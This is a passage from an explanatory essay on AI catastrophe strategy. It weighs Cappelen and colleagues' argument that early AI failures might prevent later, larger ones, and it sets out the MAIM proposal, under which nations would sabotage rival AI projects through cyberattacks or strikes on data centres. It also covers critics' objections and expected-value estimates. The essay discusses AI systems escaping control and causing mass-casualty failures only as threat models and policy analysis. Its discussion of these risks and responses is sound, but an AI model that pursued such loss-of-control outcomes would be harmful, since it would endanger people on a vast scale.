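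Optimists deny that failure is certain, but they have to believe that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Suppose that an early failure would kill 1 million people and end dangerous AI, while a late one would kill all 8 billion. Preventing the early failure is then expected to save lives only if the chance of the late one is below 1 in 8,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could ever be so reliable, because it depends on fallible people and because near-perfect control is much harder than causing damage. Using AI to protect against AI might keep safety and danger in balance on average, but a brief imbalance could be enough for disaster.

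Others accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net would limit a climber's injuries. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this depends on the same fallible people, and that some harm cannot be undone. They concede that some measures both prevent accidents and soften them, such as handles on the cliff that a falling climber can grab.

The most convincing reply is that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, because the town is now first, but it reduces the total number of deaths. Small AI failures would be similar if companies kept building more powerful systems afterwards. The 1-in-8,000 figure applies only if the early failure stops them. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the later disasters are not certain, and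 that an early one might make people more careful. That is possible, but they define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, and it would be deeply wrong to allow this in the hope that governments would learn from it.

The argument doesn't count against every precaution. A permanent ban would stop AI from becoming more powerful, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and limits on hardware as possible responses. But a ban that collapsed after 20 years could delay a disaster and make it worse, especially if chips had kept improving in the meantime.

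### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that doesn't require a worldwide ban. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and secret cyberattacks, move on to open attacks on power or cooling systems, and bomb the data centres only if all else failed. Because each country knows its rivals can do this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed.

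Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the major powers are already in this situation, and that governments should make it more stable. They recommended building data centres far from cities, telling rivals in advance which actions would lead to which responses, and allowing some form of inspection.

Yudkowsky wants an alliance to forbid dangerous AI everywhere, including in its members' own countries. Under MAIM, countries can keep developing AI as long as none seems about to take control. MAIM therefore starts with less dangerous steps than an airstrike, but it leaves more of the risk from AI in place.

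Critics doubt that threatening to sabotage rival AI projects would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, while its intentions and progress are still uncertain. A government could mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance, or miss a real one because the decisive advance was in software. It might also strike early, before its rival could disperse or protect its data centres, and the rival would have the same reason to hurry.

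Evidence from past arms races supports the worry about misjudgment. AI Frontiers notes that Americans in the 1950s believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in bombers and then in missiles. Both beliefs were false, but they contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Satellites and spies eventually made missiles easy to count, but no comparable method exists for measuring an AI system's abilities. Inspections would help, but countries willing to open their data centres to each other might also be able to negotiate a slowdown.

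Sabotage also delays superintelligence only briefly, so governments might have to repeat it. McAleese guesses that an attack that caused a one-year delay would reduce extinction risk by 1 percentage point, saving 80 million expected lives. The attack would be worth the danger only if it had less than a 4% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 2 billion people. A secret cyberattack on a cooling system might well be below that threshold, but an airstrike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country probably would not. Repeated attacks would also add to the danger, since ten attacks with a 3% chance each of starting a nuclear war would carry a total risk of about 26%.
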